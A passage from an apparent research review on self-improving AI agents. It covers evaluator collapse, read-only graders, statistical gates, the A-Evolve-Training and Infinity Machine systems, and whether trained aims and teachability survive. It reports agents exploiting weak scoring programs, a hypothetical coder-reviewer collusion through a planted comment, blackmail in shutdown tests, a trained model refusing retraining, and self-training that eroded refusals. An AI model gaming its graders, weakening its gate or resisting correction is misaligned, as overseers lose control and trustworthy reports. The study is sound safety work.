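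Lin and colleagues came close to testing this. They adapted the Red Queen Gödel Machine to run without labelled anchors and compared it with a search that also uses no labels but improves only the agent. The adapted version passed 33.7% of the office tasks and the simpler search passed 31.8%. Both passed 41.2% of a set of banking tasks. The evaluators didn't collapse, but letting them evolve brought little or no benefit. The runs lasted three rounds and did not include an anchored version, so they can't show how much the anchor would have added or whether the evaluators would have collapsed later.

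The collapse in *Who Grades the Grader?* is therefore the most direct evidence that an anchor matters. But that result concerns a metric built from small detectors. A capable model used as a judge might be less likely to collapse because it has its own knowledge of what good work looks like.

Iacob and colleagues point out that a noisy or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, and that even from a good one they learn only the distinctions it contains. If human reviewers tend to reject unusual papers, an evaluator that scores well against their decisions will probably do the same. Repeated selection on one anchor can also favour evaluators that happen to suit its items, so the designer needs a second labelled set that the search never uses.

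### Should agents be able to edit their graders?

In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue that grading scripts and logs should always stay in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox, the restricted environment where it runs code. Otherwise the agent could pass a test by changing the grading script or faking a log. Their design lets the agent edit the checks it runs on its own work before finishing a task, but not the external verifier that determines whether the task counts as solved.

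Much of the Red Queen Gödel Machine fits this rule. The agents can't edit the anchor or the program that calculates scores, and they never see the validation results. A meta agent may write the next evaluator, but it can't alter the frozen one grading its work.

The disagreement is over who may write the next evaluator. The same meta agent edits both the coder and the reviewer, so it could create a reviewer that accepts any patch containing a particular comment, and a coder that always adds that comment. If no patch in the anchor contained the comment, this would not change the reviewer's anchor score. Iacob and colleagues don't report anything like this. Their replacement rule alone would not prevent it, but read-only grading scripts would.

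Making a grader read-only stops an agent from tampering with it, but the agent can still exploit the grader's weaknesses, just as a student can learn what an examiner likes. Where no good grader exists, as in paper writing, making a poor one read-only just preserves its faults.

If reliable tests exist, the score should come from them, with a learned evaluator used at most for extra advice. Without such tests, the agent can propose new evaluators, but people should control the anchor, the comparison and the records. The designer can reduce the risk of collusion by having separate agents edit the evaluator and the task agent, and by regularly adding fresh, labelled examples of the agent's own work to the anchor. Whenever the anchor changes, the system has to score all the evaluators on it again.

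### Signs that the evaluator is failing

The most useful check compares the evaluator's verdicts on the agent's recent work with the truth. For code, tests can supply the truth. For papers or reports, people can label a small random sample each round. In the DeepSWE search, this comparison would have exposed the lenient reviewers early, even though their anchor scores were rising. The sample has to include work that the evaluator rejected, or it will reveal only work that was wrongly accepted.

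An approval rate that climbs towards 100% can be a warning sign, even before anyone labels any examples. Either the agent has mastered the task or the evaluator has stopped distinguishing good work from bad. Checking whether the evaluator rejects a few deliberately flawed examples will show which explanation is right.

A growing difference between the agent's score from its own evaluator and its score from outside evaluators suggests that the agent and its own evaluator have adapted to each other. The outside evaluators should run on different underlying models where possible, since copies of one model may miss the same problems.

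When a model trains on answers it has approved, the designer can also track how often it is right on one try and how often it is right at least once in many tries. If the first rate rises while the second falls, the model is settling on a single answer to each question, and some of those answers are probably wrong.

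## Deciding which changes are kept

A gate keeps or rejects a change based on an evaluator's score, and it can be wrong even when the evaluator is accurate on average. Suppose an agent passes 60% of tasks and a designer tries ten edits that have no effect, testing each edited version on 100 randomly drawn tasks. The best of the ten will typically score about 67% by luck, and a gate that keeps any edit that raises the score will keep it.

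A gate can also let through a change that helps now but makes later learning harder. Learning theory describes precisely when this happens.

### How far an agent can change and still learn

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) examines when an agent that keeps modifying itself can still learn from limited data. It divides self-modification into five axes.

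| Axis | What the agent changes | Example in a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | How it searches or updates | Testing and repairing code instead of writing it once |
| Representational | What it can express | Adding stored code templates |
| Architectural | How information flows between its parts | Adding a planner or a verifier |
| Substrate | The machine and memory it runs on | Moving to a different sandbox |
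| Metacognitive | Which edits it tries and approves | Revising the rule that picks edits worth trying |

Learning here means PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". A learner picks a predictor, a rule that maps inputs to answers, from a set called its class. The class is PAC learnable if some number of examples is enough for the learner to come within a chosen distance of the best predictor in the class, with a chosen probability. The same number must be enough whatever distribution the examples come from.

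That number depends on how flexible the class is. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures flexibility as the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules that answer "yes" to every number above some threshold can label a single point either way. But no threshold gives "yes" to the smaller of two numbers and "no" to the larger, so the VC dimension is 1. If the answer instead depends on the sign of a polynomial of degree *d*, the VC dimension is *d* + 1.

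A self-modifying agent can replace its hypothesis class, so Wang and colleagues pool the predictors from every class the agent could reach, given how it chooses its edits. They prove that this pooled set is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension stays below some fixed limit.

The first half of the proof covers the case where the VC dimension is at most *K*. A standard theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor's training error on *m* examples is within roughly √((*K* + log(1/δ))/*m*) of its true error. The predictor with the lowest training error therefore has nearly the lowest true error, and the gap shrinks with more data.

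If there is no limit, then for any number of examples *m*, the family can label some set of 2*m* points in every possible way. Training on *m* of them gives a learner no information about the labels of the rest, so it can only guess those and will get about a quarter of all the points wrong. Since this holds for every *m*, no amount of data is enough in all cases.

Limiting each version of the agent separately doesn't solve the problem. An agent that turns itself into one fixed program after another has a VC dimension of 0 at every moment, because a single program labels any set of points in only one way. But the set of programs it might become can still have an infinite VC dimension.

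A series of edits that each look sensible can take an agent past any limit on its complexity. Wang and colleagues describe a learner that may raise the degree of its polynomial whenever this increases its own measure of success. Raising the degree never worsens the best fit to the current data, so each increase can look justified. If nothing caps the degree, the learner eventually chooses from a family of polynomials too large to learn from reliably, however much data it has.

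### A margin and a cap

Wang and colleagues propose two gates that a change must pass. The validation gate requires that

error of the new version ≤ error of the old version − (2ε + τ),

with both errors measured on data that the agent didn't train on. Here ε is the most that measured and true error can differ for any predictor in the permitted family, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. The capacity gate requires the new version's class to lie inside a family that the designer fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most *K*. The designer can raise *K* when more training data is available.

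Suppose the old version has a measured error of 30%, ε is 2 percentage points, τ is 1 point and *K* is 20. A new version then needs a measured error of 25% or less.

| Candidate | Measured error | VC dimension | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial of degree 12 | 26% | 13 | Rejected: the gain could be luck |
| Polynomial of degree 15 | 24% | 16 | Accepted |
| Polynomial of degree 25 | 20% | 26 | Rejected: too flexible |

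The margin contains 2ε because each of the two measurements can be off by up to ε. In the worst case for a candidate that just passes, the old version's true error is 28% and the new one's is 27%, which is still an improvement of τ. Every accepted change therefore lowers the true error by at least τ, which limits how many changes can be accepted. If the best predictor in the family has an error of 10% and the old version's true error is 30%, the gate can accept at most 20 changes.

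The agent can reuse one validation set for all these decisions, because ε covers every predictor in the family at once. But the designer must fix the family and the thresholds before anyone looks at the validation results.

The guarantee also depends on what Wang and colleagues call gate integrity. An agent that can edit its gate may have an incentive to weaken it, since a weaker gate lets through more of the changes the agent wants. They suggest that designers make the gate immutable, enforce it from outside, or require every edit to the gate to preserve the same capacity limit. They don't claim to have solved the regress that results when one gate guards another.

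### Does the theory fit language-model agents?

The theory fits self-improving agents poorly in several ways. It assumes that all data comes independently from one fixed distribution, but a self-improving agent may choose its own tasks and change the environment it learns from. It also analyzes one axis at a time, while an agent may change its tools, memory and prompts together. The limit must then cover everything the combined changes can reach.

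The capacity cap is also hard to apply. For example, an agent might have a frozen model and no randomness, and be able to rewrite only a prompt of 1,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. A finite class has a VC dimension of at most the base-2 logarithm of its size, here about 16,600, so the family is learnable in principle. But keeping ε to 2 percentage points would take about 40 million validation tasks if the constant in the theorem is 1, so the cap is far too loose to help a designer decide which prompts to reject.

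An agent that fails to meet the condition loses a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution, but it may still learn well on a particular set of tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often generalise far better than worst-case bounds predict. Learnability in this sense also concerns only data, so an agent could remain learnable while becoming harder for people to teach or correct.

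The validation gate is easier to use without the rest of the theory. If the designer draws fresh tasks after the candidate is complete, the gate only has to test whether one particular version beats another. The size of the family no longer matters, so far fewer tasks are enough.

### Telling gains from luck

Fresh tasks leave the problem of repeated testing. A gate that makes a mistake 5% of the time will probably accept a useless change somewhere in a long run. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, address this by giving the whole run one error budget. If the budget is δ, the test of candidate number *k* may use

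δ / (*k*(*k* + 1)).

With a budget of 5%, the first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of accepting a useless change, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42%, and so on. These chances never add up to more than 5%, so there is at least a 95% chance that the run accepts no useless change. Failed and interrupted tests count towards the total, and restarting the program must not reset it.

Keeping this promise takes a lot of evidence. Under one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a real improvement of 5 points needs about 8,100 tasks to have an 80% chance of passing on the first attempt. By the tenth attempt, it needs about 13,100 for the same chance. Other tests may need fewer tasks, but few designers have close to that many.

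*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared how five gates perform when data is scarce. An agent modified its own prompts, memory and workflow over 30 rounds, with 200 validation examples, on three benchmarks and with two models. The table shows averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model, measured on separate test examples.

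| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that didn't help | Largest drop during a run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep whatever scores higher | 23.6 | 45.6% | 4.96 |
| PACE: limits errors in each test separately | 22.4 | 1.1% | 0.01 |
| Wu and colleagues' method, Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% | 0 |
| Wu and colleagues' method, Bernstein test | 0 | – | 0 |
| TRUST: limits the share of bad changes | 24.8 | 2.8% | 0.05 |

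The Bernstein version never accepted a change, and the Hoeffding version accepted three across all its runs. TRUST, which Gao and colleagues designed, allows some mistakes but limits the expected share of accepted changes that do serious harm. This requires less evidence than avoiding every mistake. They set a lenient limit, allowing up to 30% of accepted changes to lower the score by 10 points or more, but the results were much better than that.

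The rule of keeping any change that scored higher finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST on average, and ahead of it in two of the six combinations, even though nearly half of the changes it accepted didn't help. Over 30 rounds, the good changes outweighed the bad ones. A stricter gate mainly prevented drops along the way, which matter most when people use every version.

TRUST also uses a language model as part of the gate. The model reads the candidate and the history of earlier tests, then decides how much of the error budget to use on the next test. If the model chooses badly, it can waste the budget but can't exceed it, so the guarantee still holds. On one benchmark, the final score was 44.9% with the model's help and 43.8% without it, a difference that could be chance.

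### Noise bands and slow losses

A simpler approach is to ignore any gain smaller than the variation between identical runs, called the noise band. The strongest human attempts at TasteVal did this, and a gate can do the same by requiring a gain larger than the noise band.

In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) tested margins of this kind on an agent that rewrites its own prompt. They started from a prompt that was already good, so few real gains were left. With no margin, 54 of 120 accepted edits brought no gain, and the average score fell noticeably at some point in 7 of 10 runs. A margin of one standard error, a measure of how much luck affects the comparison, prevented those falls and kept nearly all of the total gain. Doubling the margin cut the gain by about two-thirds.

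Small losses can also add up when a gate uses a noise band as a tolerance for them. Suppose a gate lets the score on any kind of task fall by up to 5 points, because a drop that small could be due to chance. If the gate compares each candidate only with the current version, ten accepted changes can lower one of those scores by 50 points without breaking the rule. The gate can prevent this by also comparing each candidate with the agent's original score, which doesn't change.

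In another of Hamm and Zhang's experiments, one prompt had to work for six kinds of mathematical task. With two gates that checked only the average score, at least one kind of task fell more than 20 points below its starting score in 13 of 30 runs. In one run, a single edit raised the average from 39% to 61% but lowered the geometry score from 29% to 8%. With two gates that also compared each kind of task with its starting score or its best score so far, none fell that far below its starting score in any of 30 runs. The added comparisons reduced the total gain from 40–44 points to 34–37 points.

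Hamm and Zhang chose tasks that conflict with one another, so the problem may be rarer with other tasks. In all 13 runs, later edits had repaired the loss by the final prompt. If users receive only the final version, a designer may reasonably accept temporary losses for a larger gain. A separate check for each skill is more useful when people use every version or when one of the skills is a safety requirement.

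### A-Evolve-Training: when the internal score stopped working

These gates all rely on the score measuring what people want. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system at Amazon that had to decide what to keep when its scores disagreed. The system post-trained a Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters, which means it trained an existing model further, in this case to improve its reasoning. The task came from a public NVIDIA competition on logic puzzles.

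People wrote two parts that the system couldn't change. One was a base workspace containing the original model, the data pipeline, and the code for training and evaluation. The other was a set of written rules, which the paper calls a constitution. Each of the four rounds then ran as follows:

1. Eight identical workers each receive a fresh copy of the base workspace. One runs the baseline to measure noise, and seven explore different kinds of change, such as a new mix of training data.
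2. Each worker edits its copy, trains a model, fixes any failures and reports the results. Workers keep no memory from earlier rounds.
3. A collector agent summarises all the reports and compares the internal scores with the public leaderboard.
4. A meta agent rewrites the search policy for the next round. The policy contains the current recipe, the ideas to explore, a list of dead ends and the threshold that a change must pass.

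When a recipe wins, the system keeps an instruction in the policy and leaves the base workspace unchanged. Every recipe therefore starts from the same workspace, and the system can compare results across rounds. An earlier design had specialised agents pass unfinished work to one another, as a human team would. Shi and colleagues abandoned it, partly because unnoticed differences built up from one step to the next and made it unclear which change had helped.

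The scores by round were as follows.

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score | Difference | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.80 | −0.01 | The base workspace |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.00 | Basic training settings |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.00 | Combining earlier gains |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.08 | Raising the internal score |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.03 | Rebalancing the training data |

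For two rounds, the internal score was a good guide to the leaderboard score. In round 3, the workers concentrated on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's weak point, and raised its internal score on them from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. Another worker gave those puzzles less weight in training, which lowered the internal score on them but didn't hurt the leaderboard score. In round 4, the meta agent began asking for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score, and it treated a gain in the internal score alone as suspect.

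A gate that used only the internal score would have given the wrong result here, keeping round 3 for its 9-point gain and rejecting round 4 for its 4-point loss. The warning sign was the growing difference between the two scores, which any designer with a second measure can track.

Shi and colleagues seem to overstate the reversal when they present it as a discovery in which the system changed what counted as evidence. Under the written rules, the leaderboard was already authoritative and the meta agent was supposed to watch the difference between the scores. People had therefore decided which evidence would take priority in a conflict. The meta agent noticed the conflict, traced it to one kind of puzzle and worked out what to try next, which is still useful work to hand over.

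The evidence also comes from a single campaign with one model and one benchmark. On 1 June 2026, the final score of 0.86 put the system eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, one point behind the leader. But the steps from 0.84 to 0.85 and then 0.86 are small, and according to NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* (2026), one participant warned that repeated submissions could differ by a few points. The gain in round 4 may therefore be noise, although the large score difference in round 3 is harder to explain that way.

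The system also consulted the public leaderboard in every round, so the leaderboard became part of the search. Hamm and Zhang measured the effect of repeatedly choosing edits using the same small set of tasks. With ten tasks of each kind, the apparent gain exceeded the real gain by 4.6 points, even when the agent writing the edits never saw the tasks. With forty of each kind, they found no clear effect. NVIDIA based the final ranking on a private leaderboard, where one entrant who had placed second on the public leaderboard finished sixth. A private score would also be better evidence for the Amazon model.

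The meta agent could revise the threshold for accepting changes, which conflicts with Wang and colleagues' condition that the gate be protected. Allowing this made sense because the noise in the scores became clear only once the system was running. A designer can account for this noise by fixing the formula, such as two standard errors of the baseline's scores, and letting new data change the threshold it produces. The agent then can't lower the threshold simply because its changes keep failing.

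### The Infinity Machine's gate

Harish Ganesan, an independent researcher, published a complete gate with its settings in October 2026. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes an agent that searches for solutions to open research problems and can also propose changes to its own prompts, tools, skills and memory. A part of the program that the agent can't edit grades each change on two sets of tasks, a "held-in" set and a "held-out" set, with scores from 0 to 1. It applies these rules:

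- **Performance:** neither score may fall by more than 0.03, which Ganesan sets as the noise band.
- **Cost:** the new version may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current one.
- **Review:** if the gain is larger than 0.3, the change waits for a person to look at it.

Suppose the current version scores 0.60 on the held-in tasks and 0.58 on the held-out tasks, and costs $3.00 to run. The gate would treat three invented candidates as follows.

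| Candidate | Held-in | Held-out | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a checklist | 0.64 | 0.56 | $3.90 | Accepted: the fall of 0.02 is within the band, and the cost is 1.3 times as high |
| Adds tips for particular tasks | 0.70 | 0.53 | $3.30 | Rejected: the held-out score falls by 0.05 |
| Rewrites the solving routine | 0.95 | 0.93 | $2.40 | Held for review: both scores rise by 0.35 |

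A candidate with a sudden large gain is worth stopping, even if it is the best one, because the agent may have found a flaw in the scoring. Agents in the Infinity Machine exploited weak scoring programs four times. One task was to build the smallest network that could add numbers, measured by how many adjustable numbers the network contained. An agent cut the official count from five to one by rewriting the other four as fixed constants in the code. It disclosed this when asked about risks, so reading an agent's notes is an easy first step in a review.

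The gate has graded only one real candidate, a set of four lessons the agent had drawn from its earlier work, such as listing past approaches before starting a new search. With these lessons, the held-in score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 and the held-out score stayed at 1.000, but the gate rejected the change because the cost rose by a factor of 2.02, from $2.72 to $5.50. The system's improvements on published results for four problems in quantum information all came from its original, unmodified version.

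The rejection was reasonable, since a gain of 0.017 from one run per task could easily be luck. But a version that already scores 0.927 can gain at most 0.073, so the rule for human review could never have applied. A better rule for strong agents might use the share of remaining errors that a change removes. The test was also small, with three held-in tasks and two held-out ones, and Ganesan doesn't report measuring how much scores vary between identical runs.

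The rules also compare each candidate only with the current version, so small losses can add up, as they do in Hamm and Zhang's simulations. Costs can grow even faster. If five changes in a row each raise the cost by the permitted factor of 1.5, the agent will cost 7.6 times as much as it did at the start. Fixed limits on total cost and on each score would prevent this.

A gate of this kind can't detect a scoring rule that gives better solutions lower scores. In one of the Infinity Machine's autonomous runs, an agent had to design a task that rewarded smaller sorting networks, but it accidentally reversed the scale. The best known network, with 180 components, scored 0.455, and a record-breaking one with 179 would have scored 0.364, so the system would have treated it as worse. Three layers of checks missed the error, but a simple test comparing a known good solution with a known better one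 would have found it.

### What rollback can and can't undo

A gate will sometimes accept a bad change, so the designer also needs rollback, the ability to restore an earlier version. The Infinity Machine stores every version for this purpose. In A-Evolve-Training, some rollbacks take almost no work, because each round starts from the same base and the meta agent can drop a bad recipe by editing the policy.

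Wu and colleagues point out that restoring the files doesn't bring back the computing power already used or any opportunities the agent would have met on a different path. The agent's beliefs about what works may also survive. In A-Evolve-Training, the list of dead ends only grows, so if noise makes a good idea look bad in round 1, later workers may never try it again. A saved version should therefore include the agent's notes and policy as well as its weights and code, and workers should occasionally retest rejected ideas.

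The log of past tests and the error budget should be stored outside the part that a rollback restores. If the log is rolled back too, the agent can retry the same useless change until it passes by chance.

Wu and colleagues distinguish between approving a trained model and approving the procedure that trained it. Designers who undo a change also need to know which of these approvals they are reversing. A model can pass its test because one training run happened to go well. Restoring the old model withdraws the new one, but if the new procedure stays in place, the next model may have the same fault.

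### Dividing the gate between the agent and its designers

An agent can safely do much of the work that supports a gate, such as proposing changes, suggesting which ones deserve the most testing and predicting what each will do. In the Infinity Machine, the meta agent has to name the weakness it is fixing and the tasks that should improve. The system compares these predictions with the results and relies less on a meta agent that keeps getting them wrong.

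The thresholds, the test data and the final decision are better kept outside the agent, because an agent that controls all three can approve any change. A fixed program can apply the rules to routine changes and pass unusual ones to a person, so people don't have to make every decision.

Designers can test a gate with candidates whose quality they already know. If the gate requires a gain, they can submit an unchanged copy of the agent many times and measure how often it passes by luck. To check whether the gate is too strict, they can make a deliberately weakened agent the current version and submit the normal agent as the candidate. If the gate rejects the normal agent, it would probably also reject real improvements of the same size, so a long run without accepted changes would be weak evidence about the quality of the agent's ideas.

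## Setting goals and handing over functions in stages

Someone has to set the standard that a gate enforces, and this is usually the last function anyone proposes to hand over. It includes choosing sub-goals, deciding what counts as better, and setting limits that the agent must respect whatever its score. Agents already choose sub-goals. Voyager, for example, picks its own next task in Minecraft. Agents rarely decide what counts as better, and designers almost never let them set their own limits. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* surveys 1,250 papers, nearly all of which study systems that improve against a fixed outside standard while people audit the results.

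### Why goals usually come last

One reason is that a bad goal is hard to detect. If an agent chooses poor exercises, its scores on an outside test stop rising, but if it adopts a poor goal, it may look successful because it measures success by that goal. People could keep measuring the agent by the old standard, but then that standard is still in force and they haven't really handed over goal-setting. If they hand it over completely, they lose the means of finding out whether doing so was a mistake.

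Another reason is that agents have been weaker at choosing research directions than at carrying out work. The survey cites an Anthropic essay reporting that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026, but that deciding which research problems matter remained a bottleneck. The survey divides this bottleneck into checking whether a direction worked and choosing what is worth testing. Better tests can help only with the first. This reason could stop applying if models get better at choosing directions.

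A third reason is that the people who will live with the results have a claim to choose the aims, even if an agent could choose more cleverly. That claim is strong for final aims and limits, and weak for sub-goals that nobody outside the system will notice.

People may still need to revise the goals after writing them. Liu and van der Schaar say that people need to keep evaluating and updating even hard limits as the agent improves. An agent can help by finding faults in a goal, as the meta agent in A-Evolve-Training did when it noticed that a higher internal score no longer meant a better model. An agent can also propose a revision and leave the decision to people.

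All three reasons depend on the agent keeping the goals people give it. But a language model's goals come from its training, and they may not carry over to new situations or survive later changes to the agent.

### Whether trained aims hold in new situations

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct misbehavior in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, an AI agent with a strong goal discovers an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured its average rate of misbehavior across three such scenarios.

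| Extra training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour had little effect without the reasons for it. The advice conversations were as effective as 28 times the amount of data about situations like the test, even though the AI in them never has to act. The model trained on these conversations also did best in a broader automated audit.

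Training a model on situations like those in a test can make its score misleadingly good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

Another approach was to train models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. That is encouraging for systems that keep training, but the later training used environments meant to make the model less harmful. An agent choosing its own tasks might train in environments that reward cheating, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods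 to stop a model from learning to cheat there.

A more recent assessment from the same company, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is more pessimistic. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier account, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training generalized poorly. Together, the two accounts suggest that designers can't assume a trained aim will hold in a domain where they haven't tested it.

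Models already help to shape these aims. In the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, and without that step the misbehaviour rate was 19%. People had written the constitution, so Claude was applying a goal rather than choosing one. But an agent that writes training data about values can change those values. On the forum LessWrong, Lundqvist (2026, *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*) describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 for documents that would train a model to accept correction even in extreme cases. Opus added an exemption for changes that the model finds abhorrent. Lundqvist noticed the exemption only after the trained model kept refusing retraining in tests. One user's story can't show how common this is, but it is a reason to read a sample of such data before training on it.

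### Drift that nobody asked for

An agent can lose its limits even if no one gives it control of them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as a side effect of self-improvement, without an attacker. The paper looks for such changes in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

To study changes to the model, Shao and colleagues tested several systems before and after self-training. One was Absolute Zero, in which a model writes and solves its own programming tasks. All the models trained on their own generated data became less safe. When the researchers repeated the Absolute Zero training and tested the model every 10 steps for 200 steps, safety declined gradually. Some of these models had started without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, so they had less safety to lose than a finished assistant.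 But a 70-billion-parameter model with that training also became less safe. An agent that operates a computer avoided phishing websites before self-training but clicked on them afterwards.

Memory alone can have a similar effect. A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software problems and summarised the strategies that had helped, with no change to its weights. Shao and colleagues then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its prompt.

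| | Without the strategies | With the strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Produced working harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Neither | 0% | 25.0% |

The notes were about fixing software, so their purpose would not have alerted a reviewer. Perhaps they made the model more inclined to complete whatever task it received. In a quarter of cases, the agent stopped refusing but failed to produce working harmful code, so a check that counted only successful attacks would have missed more than half of the change.

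Memory can also mislead an agent about what people want. A customer service agent whose records link refunds to good ratings may start offering refunds that nobody requested. In one test, a medical agent that had learned that reassurance earned good feedback advised a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed such shortcuts in more than 60% of 40 test cases. The researchers wrote the memories to make the shortcut tempting, so the figure shows that models are vulnerable, but not how often real memories would mislead them.

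Failure rates were highest with tools. Agents that built and reused their own tools introduced possible security flaws in over 76% of cases. Agents that looked for tools online failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time.

These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may resist better. The finding still matters for the division of work because every agent in the study kept the goal people gave it. Designers who keep control of the goals therefore also need to test the limits after every kind of change, including changes to the notes. As with other scores, they should compare the results with the original agent's, because the decline can be gradual.

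### Staying teachable

An agent that passes all these tests today may still be harder to correct tomorrow. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that a self-modifying agent has to behave acceptably now and also remain teachable. An agent remains teachable if, after any series of changes the system permits, it can still absorb corrections, new rules and new goals, and apply them beyond the examples it was given.

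They describe three ways to lose this ability:

- **The agent can no longer represent the lesson.** If it simplifies its picture of the world to earn more reward, it might drop the distinctions needed to understand consent. Corrections about consent would then look like unrelated exceptions.
- **Corrections stop having much effect.** Suppose an agent learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and each of five self-edits halves the weight of the corrections. Each correction then has about 3% of its original effect, while task scores may keep rising.
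- **The agent rejects the repair.** Its rule for accepting changes might come to treat anything that makes it easier to correct as a threat to its performance.

If corrections tend to lower an agent's reward, changes that weaken those corrections will tend to raise it, so a search for higher reward may select those changes even if the agent isn't hostile to correction. Corrections can also fail even if updates keep running. For example, an agent corrected for emailing one client without permission might learn an exception for that client and go on emailing the others without permission.

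The supporting experiment is weak. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier to a fixed limit and let another copy train for longer. The two had similar accuracy, at 91.7% and 91.5%. Both then received the same corrective training, which improved accuracy on new examples by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second. The reported spread in each figure was several times larger than the difference between them. The classifier also never modified itself, so although the result fits the theory, it is little evidence of what a self-improving agent would do.

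Developers can restore a saved copy if they notice that an agent has become unteachable, which weakens the argument somewhat. An agent that readily accepts correction is also a risk, because it will accept correction from whoever controls the channel, including an attacker or a careless teacher. Teachability is therefore useful only if the designer also protects the source of the corrections.

Wang and colleagues propose directly measuring how much an agent still responds to correction. A designer could copy the agent every few rounds, train the copy on a fixed set of corrections, and test it on situations outside that set. Suppose the corrections teach the agent to ask before emailing outsiders. If they raise compliance from 20% to 80% in the original agent but only from 20% to 50% in the current one, the current agent has kept half of its original response to correction.

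They also suggest reserving some capacity, such as a small set of added weights that only corrective training may change. This might reduce performance somewhat, which they compare to keeping a safe braking distance. For an agent with frozen weights, a simpler version would be a section of the prompt that only people can edit and a regular test of whether the agent still follows it.

### Ways of sharing the work

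Liu and van der Schaar sketch three ways for people and agents to share metacognition.

In **shared responsibility**, people and agents oversee learning together, and each takes the functions that suit its strengths. This resembles older ways of dividing functions between people and machines, and it is difficult for the same reason, which is that each side's strengths keep changing.

In **hierarchical guidance**, people set the objectives and limits, and the agent manages its learning within them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, tested a similar arrangement, except that the agents improved other models. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 one fault to reduce at a time, such as deception or flattery, and public benchmarks to measure it. Privacy violations had three benchmarks, according to Anthropic's *Automated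 researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). The agents searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes at a time.

The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults and largely preserved the models' other abilities. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimised for, in long simulated conversations and on larger models. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who each had up to eight hours. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't help. So people added little to the choice of method here, but they had decided which faults mattered and which benchmarks would measure them. Chen and colleagues consider this kind of work comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark measures whether a fix works, so catching errors doesn't depend on fallible human judgment. The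 same reasoning counts against giving an agent this much freedom where no good benchmark exists.

In **gradual handoff**, control moves to the agent as it becomes more capable, trustworthy and transparent. Liu and van der Schaar compare this to a student moving from closely supervised classes to independent research. Those three qualities may not improve together. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models gain this ability, people can learn less from reading what they write. A handoff that depended on capability alone could therefore speed up just as supervision became harder.

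The three arrangements can coexist in one system. People might set limits permanently, hand over the choice of tasks in stages and share the work of judging results.

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argued that developers should make AI better at doing research with people, so that both improve, rather than build AI that improves without people. They expect this to be faster as well as safer. Under this proposal, a designer would judge an agent partly by how much its human colleagues improve at choosing and checking research. Chen and colleagues found that human ideas didn't improve the agents' work when the goal was already measurable. This counts against the claim about speed in such cases, but not in the earlier step of deciding what to measure.

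Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, would like to widen what the system can edit. They write in *Hyperagents* that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to change every part of itself, including how it evaluates agents. Foerster worked on both papers, and the positions are less opposed than they look, because *Hyperagents* describes what such a system could do in a sandbox under human oversight, while the case for co-improvement concerns what developers should aim for. The two conflict if someone proposes letting an agent edit its own evaluation outside the sandbox. So far the evidence favours caution, since agents that could rewrite even the rule for choosing parents did no better than the handcrafted rule.

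### Testing whether an agent is ready

A gradual handoff needs evidence that the agent can direct its own learning. Liu and van der Schaar describe three ways to collect it.

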